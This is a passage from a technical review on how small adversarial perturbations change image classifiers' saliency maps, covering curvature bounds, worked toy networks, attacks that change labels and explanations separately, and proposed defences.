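As with a linear score, the attacker does best with $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that preprocessing and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) keep the lengths of $x$ and $w$ roughly fixed, so $g'$ and $g''$ do not depend on the size of the picture. The sum $\|w\|_1$ does. For a weight vector of length 1 with equal entries it is $\sqrt{n}$, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet one. A step of one grey level then gives $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 \approx 0.22$ for the small picture and 1.5 for the large one. (A unit that relies on only a few pixels gains much less from a larger picture.)

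For the same model, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound that holds at any distance:

$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\| \le \max_z |g''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \, \|\delta\|.$$

By the mean value theorem, $g'$ changes by $w \cdot \delta$ times the value of $g''$ at some point in between. Since $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, the change is at most $\max_z|g''(z)|\,\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, which is proportional to $\beta$ for softplus. The bound for integrated gradients contains a similar curvature term and a second term, $\max_z|g'(z)|\,\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, that does not depend on curvature. Integrated gradients multiply slopes by pixel values, so they change slightly with the image even when the score is linear.

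The one-unit model is seriously limited as an explanation of the attacks because its gradient is always a multiple of the same vector $w$. A perturbation therefore multiplies every pixel's importance by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its sum, which leaves $|w_i| / \sum_j |w_j|$ for every picture, so the top 1,000 pixels and the centre of mass stay the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* calls this the simplest model open to attack, but perturbations cannot change the model's explanations by the paper's own measures.

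What matters is the part of $H\delta$ that does not point along the gradient. Write $N(x) = \nabla S(x) / \|\nabla S(x)\|$ for the gradient map scaled to length 1. Then

$$N(x+\delta) - N(x) \approx \frac{1}{\|\nabla S\|}\Big[ H\delta - (N \cdot H\delta)\, N \Big].$$

The bracket subtracts from $H\delta$ its component along the gradient, which leaves nothing in the one-unit model. The gradient's direction is also vulnerable where the score is nearly flat, because the factor in front is large there and a small change in the slopes is a large change in their proportions. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measure attacks by this normalised difference because software usually normalises maps before displaying them. The difference equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps, and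 ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions.

To turn the gradient, a network needs at least two hidden units with different weights. An appendix by Ghorbani and colleagues treats the general case $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, for which

$$\nabla S = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j, \qquad H = \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j w_j^\top.$$

The gradient is now a mixture of weight vectors, and a perturbation can change the proportions. If the weight vectors are at right angles to one another, the perturbation that changes the gradient most is parallel to just one of them, the one with the largest $|v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The perturbation that changes the score most is parallel to the gradient itself. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the two directions differ unless $g' = g''$. That exception looks like a mistake, because apart from ties for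 the largest value, the directions coincide only when a single unit supplies the entire gradient, whatever $g$ is.

### Swapping the halves of a picture

A small network shows how far this can go. Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey so that values can be negative. One hidden unit adds up the left half and another adds up the right half:

$$S(x) = \mathrm{softplus}\Big(\sum_{\text{left}} x_i\Big) + \mathrm{softplus}\Big(\sum_{\text{right}} x_i\Big), \qquad \beta = 1.$$

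Suppose the picture's visible content sums to zero in each half. Every pixel on the left also has an extra 0.001, and every pixel on the right has 0.001 less. This difference is invisible, but across the 5,000 pixels in each half, it gives the two units inputs of 5 and −5. The attacker now lowers each left pixel by 0.002 and raises each right pixel by the same amount, about half a grey level.

| | Original | Halfway | After the attack |
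|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the left half | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Sum of the right half | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Score | 5.013 | 1.386 | 5.013 |
| Slope at each left pixel | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Slope at each right pixel | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Left half's share of the map | 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |

The slopes come from the derivative of softplus, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The score is exactly the same as before, but the heat map now highlights the right half of the image instead of the left. Its centre of mass moves from about column 26 to column 75, and the gradient turns by 89 degrees, a normalised difference of 1.40. An image file that stores only whole grey levels cannot store a shift of half a level, but changing about half the pixels by one full level changes the sums by the same amount.

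Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the map. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.002 at random, each sum typically moves by $0.002 \times \sqrt{5000} \approx 0.14$, and the left half keeps more than 99% of the map.

The two estimates from the start of this section fail badly on this attack. Softplus is almost straight at 5 and at −5, so $H\delta$ predicts that the left half keeps 92.7% of the map. For the score, $\nabla S \cdot \delta$ predicts a fall of 9.9. The perturbation carries both sums across zero, where softplus bends most, and the Hessian at the original picture contains almost no trace of that bend. An exact formula has to add up the Hessian along the whole way:

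$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\; dt.$$

The estimates do work for a picture that already lies in the bend. If both sums start at zero, shifting the halves by only 0.0001 in opposite directions lowers the left half's share from 50% to 37.8%, close to the estimated 37.5%. The score rises from 1.386 to 1.448, while the estimated change was zero.

The example is contrived because the picture lies close to the bends of both units. If the left half had summed to 500, a shift of 10 would not have changed its slope. But a trained image network has a great many units, and a picture would have to be far from all their bends for a small change to leave the gradient the same. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a drawing that has two input features. The boundary between two classes consists of nearly straight pieces, and near a join, a small step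 turns the gradient of the loss from horizontal to vertical.

### Surfaces of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the bends geometrically. The pictures for which the winning class has the same score $c$ form a surface $\{x : S(x) = c\}$ with one dimension fewer than the input space, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, at right angles to this surface, so the normalised gradient map $N(x)$ gives the surface's unit normal. A successful manipulation moves a picture a short way to another point on (very nearly) the same surface, where the normal points in a different direction. This suggests that the surface is strongly bent.

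Principal curvatures measure the bending. As a point moves along the surface, the normal tilts. In each of $n-1$ special directions, all at right angles to one another, it tilts exactly in line with the movement, and the rate of tilting per unit of distance is a principal curvature $\lambda_i$. On a sphere of radius $r$ they all have size $1/r$. On a plane they are all zero. For two directions $u$ and $v$ within the surface, the link to the Hessian is

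$$v \cdot D_u N = \frac{v^\top H u}{\|\nabla S\|},$$

where $D_u N$ is the rate at which the normal changes in direction $u$. Up to a sign convention, the principal curvatures are therefore the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. For the one-unit model the surfaces of equal output are the planes $w \cdot x = \text{constant}$. They have no curvature, which agrees with the finding that its normalised map never changes. In the picture with two halves, 9,998 of the 9,999 principal curvatures are zero, and the remaining one does all the damage.

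Mehrpanah and colleagues also set out to connect the Hessian of the 2017 attack with this curvature, but they use the graph of the score, which is a surface in a space with one extra dimension for the score. They treat this graph as locally equivalent to the surface of equal output. The one-unit model is a counterexample, since the graph of $g(w \cdot x)$ is curved wherever $g''$ is not zero, while its surfaces of equal output are flat. The surface of equal output is the relevant one for a map that software normalises before display.

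The central result of Dombrowski and colleagues, their Theorem 1, limits how much the map can change between two pictures on the same surface:

$$\|N(p) - N(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0).$$

- $p$ is the original picture, and $p_0$ is another picture with exactly the same score, within some small straight-line radius of $p$.
- $d_g(p, p_0)$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route between the pictures that stays on the surface.
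- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on the surface within that radius.
- $\beta$ is the sharpness of the network's softplus units, and $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the weights.

The theorem requires that, within the radius, the surface is in one piece and the gradient on it is never shorter than some positive length $c$.

The proof uses the fact that a softplus unit has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative proportional to $\beta$. Differentiating the network twice gives $\|H\|_F \le \beta\tilde{C}$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The constant $\tilde{C}$ has one term for each layer $m$. Each term is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, with the norms for layers 1 to $m$ squared. Dividing by the shortest gradient length, $c$, limits the curvature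 to at most $\beta C$, where $C = \tilde{C}/c$. Over each stretch of the route, the normal can turn by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the stretch, and adding up the stretches gives the theorem.

Ghorbani and colleagues had sketched a similar limit in an appendix, as a product over layers, and called it suggestive rather than conclusive. They were right to be cautious, because the sketch relies on the false assumption that multiplying two functions' Lipschitz bounds gives a Lipschitz bound for the product of the functions. For example, $x$ has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the slope of $x$ times $x$ has no upper limit.

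### What the bound shows

The theorem guarantees that if the surface is nearly flat and the route is short, an attacker can change the map only slightly. A curved surface does not necessarily make the map change, because a perturbation may never reach the curved part. But the theorem does imply that if the normal has changed by an amount $D$ over a route of length $d$, the curvature must be at least $D/d$ somewhere nearby.

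The bound is numerically weak. In the picture with two halves, the largest curvature on the route is about 13.8 and the route is 0.231 long, so the bound on the change is about 3.2. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the theorem rules out nothing here, even with the exact curvature and distance. The version with $C$ is looser still because it multiplies the weight norms of every layer, much like the Lipschitz bound for AlexNet.

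Gentler bends mean a smaller $\beta$, which lowers the bound on how much the gradient can turn. This is why Dombrowski and colleagues recommend smoothing. They prove the theorem only for gradient maps. In experiments, they found similar behaviour in layer-wise relevance propagation and related methods, but they leave the theory for those methods to future work. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that something other than curvature sets the limit for the attention weights of transformers.

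*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simpler bound that does without the surface. If the Frobenius norm of the Hessian is at most $K$ everywhere between the two pictures, then

$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\| \le K\, \|\delta\|.$$

This follows directly from the integral formula. It uses the straight-line distance, which an attacker's budget limits, and it holds even if the score changes. But it also counts changes that only brighten or dim the whole map.

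The simpler bound also sets a minimum for the Hessian, which is the best argument for calling curvature the cause of unstable gradient maps. If the gradient of a smooth network changes a lot over a short distance, the Hessian must be large somewhere on the straight line between the two pictures. In the example, the slopes change by 0.987 at each of 10,000 pixels, so the gradient changes by a vector of length 98.7 over a distance of 0.2. The Hessian's norm must therefore reach at least 493 somewhere on that line, and at the halfway point it is 1,768.

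### Kinks

Both bounds fail for ReLU networks, which most of the early attacks targeted. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the right-hand side of Theorem 1 goes to infinity.

The slope of each softplus unit rises from 0 to 1 whatever $\beta$ is, but a larger $\beta$ fits this rise into a shorter stretch, roughly $1/\beta$ wide. Curvature is the amount of turning per unit of distance, so it grows with $\beta$, and at a ReLU kink the distance is zero. With ReLU units in the two-half network, the score is exactly 5 before and after the attack, while the left half's share falls from 100% to 0. The surface of equal output becomes three flat pieces, and the normal jumps by 45 degrees at each of the two joins.

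A given ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions, so its gradient can take only a finite number of values, and the jump between any two of them is bounded. The ratio of the change in the gradient to the distance between the inputs has no upper limit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that an attacker can make the jump in a ReLU network's map arbitrarily large, which can't be true of the gradient map of a given network.

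Kinks are not the only source of turning in a ReLU network. It also depends on which output the map explains. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the gradient of the log-probability instead of the score, and this has second derivatives that do not vanish even with ReLU units, because the softmax function is smooth. For class $c$ the gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\, (\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k).$$

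Inside a linear region, the differences in brackets are constant and only the probabilities $p_k$ vary. With two classes, the sum has a single term, so the map can change in magnitude but not direction, as in the one-unit model. When there are three or more classes, the relative weights of the terms vary with the input, so the map's direction changes gradually even when the input doesn't cross a kink.

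### The long way round

Theorem 1 uses the geodesic distance, which is measured along the surface, while an attacker is limited to a small straight-line change. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the geodesic distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images can have drastically different explanation maps.

The picture with two halves shows only a mild form of this. The straight line between the two versions is $0.002 \times \sqrt{10000} = 0.2$ long and leaves the surface, because the score along it dips to 1.386. The route on the surface goes around the dip and is 0.231 long, about 16% more. For any network that adds two softplus units in this way, the route on the surface is at most 41% longer than the straight line, because it never doubles back.

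A larger gap between the straight-line distance and the distance along the surface requires a surface that folds. For example, a ReLU network with two input pixels can compute the score $S = x_2 - 10|x_1|$ exactly, since $|x_1|$ is the sum of $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, -x_1)$. The inputs with a score of zero form a narrow V. The points (−0.01, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.1) are on opposite arms of the V, 0.02 apart in a straight line. The route along the V, down to the tip and up again, is 0.201 long, about ten times as far. The gradient changes from (10, 1) at the first point to (−10, 1) at the second. Scaled to unit length, the two gradients differ by 1.99, where the maximum is 2.

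A heat map of absolute values would still look the same at both points, because only a sign has changed. Taking absolute values can hide a change in the gradient but never enlarge it, so the theorem's upper bound holds for these maps too. The fold also shows why the theorem requires the surface to be in one piece. A small circle around one of the points can contain parts of both arms but not the tip that joins them, and then the theorem does not apply.

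### Curvature in trained networks

Direct measurements of curvature are recent and concern a related surface, the decision boundary between two classes. This boundary is the set of inputs where the two classes' scores are equal, so it is a surface of equal output for the difference $S_i - S_j$. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) computed principal curvatures for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the network with smooth units in place of ReLU to obtain second derivatives.

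At every point examined, the decision boundary curved towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. It curved much more in directions that an adversarial search had found than in random ones. It also curved more where it separated a test picture from an adversarial example than where it separated two test pictures. Training on adversarial examples flattened the boundary.

The contrast between searched and random directions fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that deliberate perturbations changed maps far more than noise of the same size. The evidence is indirect, however, because a gradient map depends on the surface through the picture on which one class's score is constant, while Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary some distance away, for a difference of two scores.

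Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how far the gradient itself turns. They searched for the worst small perturbation of each of 500 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their sensitivity measure is the normalised difference between gradients minus a penalty for changing the output. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 it averaged 0.61, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees if the penalty is small. The standard deviation was almost as large as the average, so some gradients turned much further and others hardly at all. For a vision transformer the average was only 0.11, or about 6 degrees under the same assumption.

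### What each fragility needs

Both kinds of attack depend on the large number of pixels, because many tiny changes add up in a hidden unit's input just as they do in a linear score. If the two-half picture had 100 pixels instead of 10,000, with the same weights, the attacker would have to shift each pixel by 51 grey levels to swap the map. Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute both fragilities at least partly to high dimensionality.

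Only the attack on the gradient map requires curvature. The linear argument of 2014 showed that an invisible change can flip the label a linear classifier gives a large picture, but no change to the picture can alter the classifier's gradient map, because the gradient is the same for every input. Curvature may still make labels easier to flip, since Paiton and colleagues report that networks with more curved boundaries are also more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

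The explanation can also change while the label stays fixed. Suppose the two-half network has a second class whose score is always −1. Softplus is never negative, so the first class wins for every picture and no perturbation can change the label. A change of half a grey level still moves the explanation from one side of the picture to the other.

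## Can the label and the explanation be changed independently?

It is easy to write down scores for which only one of the two is fragile. With a linear score, a change of one grey level can flip the label of a large photograph, while the gradient map stays exactly the same. The opposite case needs only two pixels, $u$ and $v$:

$$S(u,v) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000u) + 0.01\sin(1000v).$$

Suppose a classifier scores a two-pixel image as $1 + 0.01\sin(1000u) + 0.01\sin(1000v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the pixel values, and chooses the label by whether the score is above or below 0. The score always stays between 0.98 and 1.02, so no perturbation can change the label. The explanation is a saliency map that divides importance between the pixels according to the size of their slopes, $10\cos(1000u)$ and $10\cos(1000v)$. When both pixels are black ($u = v = 0$), each slope is 10, so each pixel gets half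 of the map. Raising $u$ by about 0.0016, less than half a grey level, reduces its slope to 0, so $v$ gets the whole map, while the score rises only from 1 to 1.01.

The sine terms never shift the score by more than 0.02, but they supply the entire gradient. Training would do little to remove such ripples, because the loss depends on the score, which the ripples barely change. The example also shows that a map can be fragile even when the input has few pixels. In the picture with two halves, tiny changes had to add up over 10,000 pixels, whereas here the score rises and falls within less than two grey levels.

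Neither fragility implies the other, then, but trained networks could lie anywhere between these extremes.

### The angle between the two fragile directions

In a network with one hidden unit, the perturbation that changes the score most also changes the gradient most. Ghorbani and colleagues expected larger networks to differ, and measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They used a softplus version of their small CIFAR-10 network, retrained from the ReLU weights. The score changes fastest along its gradient, and the gradient changes fastest along the Hessian eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. They present the angles as a histogram, next to a second one for influence functions on the 200 flower pictures. They title the pair "Orthogonality of Prediction and Interpretation Fragile Directions", but conclude only that the two fragilities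 can be orthogonal.

A right angle is not very remarkable here, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, which puts them within about a degree of perpendicular. An angle of 70 degrees would be much further from chance, since its cosine of 0.34 is about 19 times the typical value.

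The angle, $\varphi$, also doesn't need to be close to 90 degrees for an attacker to change the gradient considerably while holding the score steady. The attacker can use a perturbation of the same length perpendicular to the score's gradient, and the best one changes the gradient by at least $\sin\varphi$ times the maximum. At 30 degrees, the attacker can therefore achieve at least half the maximum change without changing the score to first order.

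The two-layer derivation by Ghorbani and colleagues, which uses perpendicular weight vectors, also predicts wide angles. If $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine between the two directions is $1/\sqrt{h}$. The angle therefore grows with the number of units, from 45 degrees for two to 84 degrees for a hundred.

Real weights do not satisfy the assumption. The first layer of the network in the experiment has 96 filters, each of which reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. No more than 27 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in 27 dimensions. Overlap between the weights can remove the effect completely. Take $h$ weight vectors of length 1, let every pair have the same small positive inner product $\rho$, and let all units contribute equally to both the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient then points along the sum of the weight vectors, and so does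 the Hessian's leading eigenvector:

$$H \sum_k w_k \;=\; a \sum_j w_j \Big( w_j \cdot \sum_k w_k \Big) \;=\; a\,\big(1 + (h-1)\rho\big) \sum_j w_j,$$

where $a$ is the common contribution of each unit. The angle is zero however small $\rho$ is. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a hundred units, this eigenvalue is 12 times as large as any other. The symmetric case is as artificial as the perpendicular one, but together they show that the derivation only proves that the directions can differ.

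Another measurement appears to contradict the histogram. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports a large inner product between the gradient and the leading eigenvector, which would mean that the two directions are close. However, it uses the gradient and Hessian of the loss, and the loss curves along its own gradient even when the score is linear. For two classes and a linear margin $m = w \cdot x + b$ in favour of the correct label, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and its Hessian is

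$$p\,(1-p)\, w w^\top,$$

with $p$ the probability of the correct label. All of this curvature lies in the direction of $w$, although the gradient map of the score never changes. Both findings can therefore be true of the same network.

### What an attacker may want

Attackers can change the input in directions other than the most fragile one, so a more direct test is to let them pursue a goal for both the label and the explanation at once. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to change, keep or ignore the label, and likewise for the explanation.

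| | Change the explanation | Keep the explanation | Ignore the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label | dual attack | explanation-preserving attack | ordinary adversarial example |
| Keep the label | prediction-preserving attack | no attack | no attack |
| Ignore the label | explanation-only attack | no attack | no attack |

The explanation attacks of 2017 and 2019 change the explanation map but keep the label. An attacker who wants to get a wrong label past a reviewer can use an explanation-preserving attack, which changes only the label, because an ordinary adversarial example often produces a strange map that could alert the reviewer. A dual attack produces both a wrong label and a map chosen by the attacker.

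Whether an attack deceives a person depends partly on that person's expertise. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) considers the possible combinations of label and explanation, assuming that a person sees both along with the input. A map that supports the wrong label can make a user more confident in it, while a map that still fits the true class may look sensible but clash with the label. Experts will notice either problem unless the case is ambiguous, as when a photograph contains two objects and the network names and highlights the secondary one.

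Noppel also points out that defending against one of these attacks can help another. Keeping the explanation map stable hinders an attacker who wants to change the map and keep the label, but it helps one who wants to change the label unnoticed. A defender could instead require the map to change whenever the label does, but that would help an attacker who wants to change both and would accept any different map.

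### Random labels with random maps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, carried out both attacks in the top row that involve explanations. They looked for a picture $x'$ within the budget that minimises

$$-\log p_{c}(x') + \lambda\, \big\|R(x') - R^{\text{target}}\big\|^2,$$

where $c$ is the wrong label they want, $p_c$ its probability and $\lambda$ a number that balances the two goals. They used projected gradient descent with signed steps. The search worked better when it first ran several hundred steps on the label alone and only then added the map.

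Their classifiers were two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified pictures for each. They attacked four explanation methods that work in quite different ways:

- The gradient map, computed here from the probability of the class instead of its score.
- CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which weights the grids of the last convolutional layer by the network's own final weights for the class.
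- MASK, which searches for the smallest area that it must replace with noise to make the probability collapse.
- RTS, a second network trained to predict a mask of the important area in one pass.

In the first experiment, the attack had to give each picture a random wrong label while preserving its original map. It succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and the average confidence in the wrong label was at least 0.98. The maps changed less than half as much as under the ordinary attack. The overlap between the areas highlighted before and after the attack, as a fraction of their union, exceeded 0.5 for every explanation method and 0.9 for RTS. On a network that sorts skin lesions into seven conditions, it exceeded 0.62 for all four methods.

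Changing the label while preserving the explanation map could be easy if label attacks disturb the map only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose both the target label and the target map at random. In one version, the target map was a bright rectangle or circle at a random position. In the other, it was the map of an unrelated picture whose class was neither the original label nor the target label. The attack on ResNet-50 still produced the target label in at least 99% of cases.

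How closely the attack matched the chosen map varied by explanation method. Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For random patches, CAM's map ended up 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original, RTS's 0.07 and 0.49, and MASK's 0.15 and 0.42. The result for the gradient map was much weaker, at 0.10 from the target but only 0.16 from the original. These distances don't show how near each map was to the target before the attack. A gradient map is usually dark almost everywhere, and so is a target with one bright patch, so some of the closeness was probably there already. More recent attacks do better. On undefended networks, those of Hahnemann and colleagues (2026) changed every label and matched the target map in 99.3% of cases.

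Zhang and colleagues infer a "prediction-interpretation gap". They think an explanation only partially describes the classifier's behavior, so an attacker can manipulate the label and the explanation separately. They suggest that the gap arises because each explanation method captures one aspect of the network. For example, a gradient map uses only slopes, CAM uses the internal grids, and MASK uses the link between input and output.

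### Transferability between explanation methods

If each method captures a different aspect of the model's behavior, a picture that fools one method should not fool the others. Zhang and colleagues took altered pictures that the model mislabeled but whose map from one method stayed close to the original, and computed their maps with the other three methods. The table gives the average distance from the original map on ResNet-50, so a small number means that the attack is hard to detect from the map.

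| Map examined | Attack on gradient map | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack on label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Each attack works well against the explanation method it targets. Against the others, the distances are mostly close to those of a label-only attack, which ignores the explanation, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that transferability is low. It isn't zero, though. Pictures made against CAM moved the maps of MASK and RTS about 36% and 41% less than the label-only attack did, while pictures made against MASK moved the RTS map more than three times as far as the label-only attack did.

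A practical suggestion is to check several explanation methods at once, since an attack hidden from one will often show up in another. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker could respond by including all of the methods in the attack's objective.

Low transferability is less conclusive evidence about the cause of the gap. It shows that the four methods respond differently to changes near the same picture. Two methods can do so while both describe the network correctly, just as a slope and an average height both correctly describe a hill. An attack that holds one of these quantities fixed may still change the other.

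### When the map has to add up to the score

For some explanation methods, the label and the explanation can't be changed fully independently. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the entries of its map sum to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for a fixed baseline. If the score changes, the absolute changes in the entries must therefore add up to at least as much. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this inequality and acknowledge that it puts the attacker's two goals in conflict, although they expect the constraint to be loose in practice.

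Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, turned the conflict into a reply. They argue that earlier attacks looked easy because researchers checked the map for a single class. Suppose someone checks two maps, $R_y$ for the original label and $R_{y'}$ for the new one. To flip the label, the attacker must close the gap between the two scores, and by completeness every change in a score shows up in its map. Therefore

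$$\|R_y(x') - R_y(x)\|_1 + \|R_{y'}(x') - R_{y'}(x)\|_1 \;\ge\; S_y(x) - S_{y'}(x),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes of all entries. The right-hand side depends only on the original picture, so a larger budget does not help.

To test this, Boopathy and colleagues searched for attacks that flip the label while changing the CAM explanation as little as possible. CAM also satisfies completeness. In their example, the attack makes the network label a monkey as a fish. The combined change in the monkey and fish maps stayed high and hardly fell as the budget grew. When they penalised changes in the monkey map alone, that map stayed close to the original, but the fish map changed even more than under an ordinary attack.

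The inequality is correct, but it sets a minimum for the total change in the maps, not for the change a person sees. Suppose the two scores are 10 and 6, and an attacker multiplies every entry of the first map by 0.7 and every entry of the second by 1.5. The scores become 7 and 9, so the label flips, and the maps change by 6 in total, more than the required 4. But software that rescales each map before displaying it would show the same two heat maps as before.

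A change in the explanation can also be spread too thinly to notice. In the linear example with 150,528 values and an average weight of 0.01, changing each value by one grey level shifted the score by 5.9. The entries of gradient times input also change by 5.9 in total, but each changes by only 0.00004. A typical entry for a mid-grey value is 0.005, so the map changes by less than 1%. The change is easier to notice in a coarse map. CAM on ResNet-50 has 49 cells, so a change of 5.9 averages 0.12 per cell, while a score of 10 averages only 0.2 per cell. The reply by Boopathy and colleagues is therefore stronger for the coarse maps they tested than for maps with an entry for every pixel.

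### Partial independence or spare room

We can learn little about explanations from double attacks that flip the label and leave the map the same. A linear two-class score allows this, even though its gradient map lists the weights the classifier uses and so is as faithful as any explanation of a linear score can be. The map describes how the score responds to each pixel, while the label depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. An attacker can therefore move the score across the threshold without changing the map.

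Random target maps are a harder test, because a linear score would not allow them at all. Attacks might still succeed because a perturbation of an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 adjustable values, while the wrong label imposes one condition on them and a complete target for CAM imposes 49 more. Unless the conditions contradict one another, a solution exists to first order, and an enormous number of directions remain free. Zhang and colleagues similarly remark that the space of adversarial inputs is large enough to contain ones with the desired explanation. On this reading, success reflects the size of the input and reveals little about the explanation method.

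The count is different for a gradient map, which has as many entries as the picture has values. A target that specifies every entry leaves no spare directions, which fits the weaker result for gradient maps in the patch experiment. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gradient map's relative robustness to the difficulty of keeping the gradient intact while using it to change the label. The linear score is a counterexample, at least after software has rescaled the map.

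Even when the input has enough directions to meet both goals, the perturbation must stay within the attacker's size budget, and the length it needs depends on how closely the goals are linked. Suppose the attacker wants to move the score by a fixed amount while holding one feature of the map constant, and the directions that change the two fastest are an angle $\varphi$ apart. The shortest perturbation that does both is $1/\sin\varphi$ times as long as one that only moves the score. The length is the same if the directions are perpendicular, doubles at 30 degrees, and is almost six times as long at 10 degrees. Since tiny perturbations often suffice to flip a label, an attacker may have room in the budget even for closely linked goals. Both the ordinary and the double attack can then succeed nearly 100% of the time, so the smallest budget at which each works would be more informative about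 the link than their success rates.

Experiments in which the ordinary attack often fails give some idea of how much harder it is to control the explanation as well as the label. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares projected gradient descent on the label with a version of Zhang and colleagues' attack that also aims at a target explanation map. The inputs were three synthetic datasets and one of heart recordings (ECGs), and the explanations came from TimeX++, a method that marks the relevant stretches of a signal. Agreement with the target map is scored from 0 to 1.

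| Data | Label success, label only | Label success, both goals | Map agreement, label only | Map agreement, both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 84.6% | 79.5% | 0.258 | 0.617 |
| SeqComb-UV | 50.2% | 46.8% | 0.465 | 0.533 |
| SeqComb-MV | 74.5% | 73.5% | 0.484 | 0.630 |
| ECG | 94.6% | 93.5% | 0.639 | 0.705 |

Adding the second goal lowered label success by one to five percentage points, which is little more than the uncertainty in the figures. But the map improved only moderately in three of the four datasets, so the comparison shows that a partial match reduces label success only slightly, and a full match may reduce it more.

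A larger input can also make the attacker's task harder. Wang and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that one signed step towards a wrong label leaves at least $c\,\varepsilon\,(n - |A|)$ of importance outside a target region $A$, where $n$ is the number of input values, $|A|$ the size of the region and $c$ a positive constant. The step changes every value a little, and the importance left outside the region adds up as $n$ grows. The theorem covers a single step that ignores the explanation, so it does not limit a double attack, but it explains why the attacker has to work to keep the map concentrated. Their attack changes only a few connected stretches of the signal, and on LowVar it reached 84.8% label success with an agreement of 0.845. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) describes a similar conflict for images, where perturbations that change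 the label tend to fall on the most informative parts of the picture, which the map also highlights.

The best evidence that the attack's success depends on more than the number of pixels comes from a defence by Zhang and colleagues. They retrained the RTS network so that its maps for attacked pictures would differ as much as possible from the original ones, without changing the classifier or the number of pixels. Maps for ordinary pictures hardly changed, but the attack could no longer reproduce the original map alongside a wrong label. If the number of pixels alone explained the attack's success, retraining the explainer should have made no difference. The gap between classifier and explainer that the attack exploits therefore depends partly on the explanation method, at least for RTS. Vadillo and colleagues leave open whether this gap also exists in networks that learn to classify and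 explain at the same time. A narrower gap need not mean a better explanation. The retrained network learned to react to adversarial examples, which makes it useful for detecting them even if its maps describe the classifier no more faithfully than before.

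## Does a network with robust labels also have robust explanations?

The double attacks in the previous section worked against networks without defences. Training a network to resist attacks on its labels also changes its maps, and the first evidence was visual. An ordinary network's gradient map tends to look like noise, while a robust network's often shows the object's outline. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) credit Tsipras and colleagues with this observation and try to explain it in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*.

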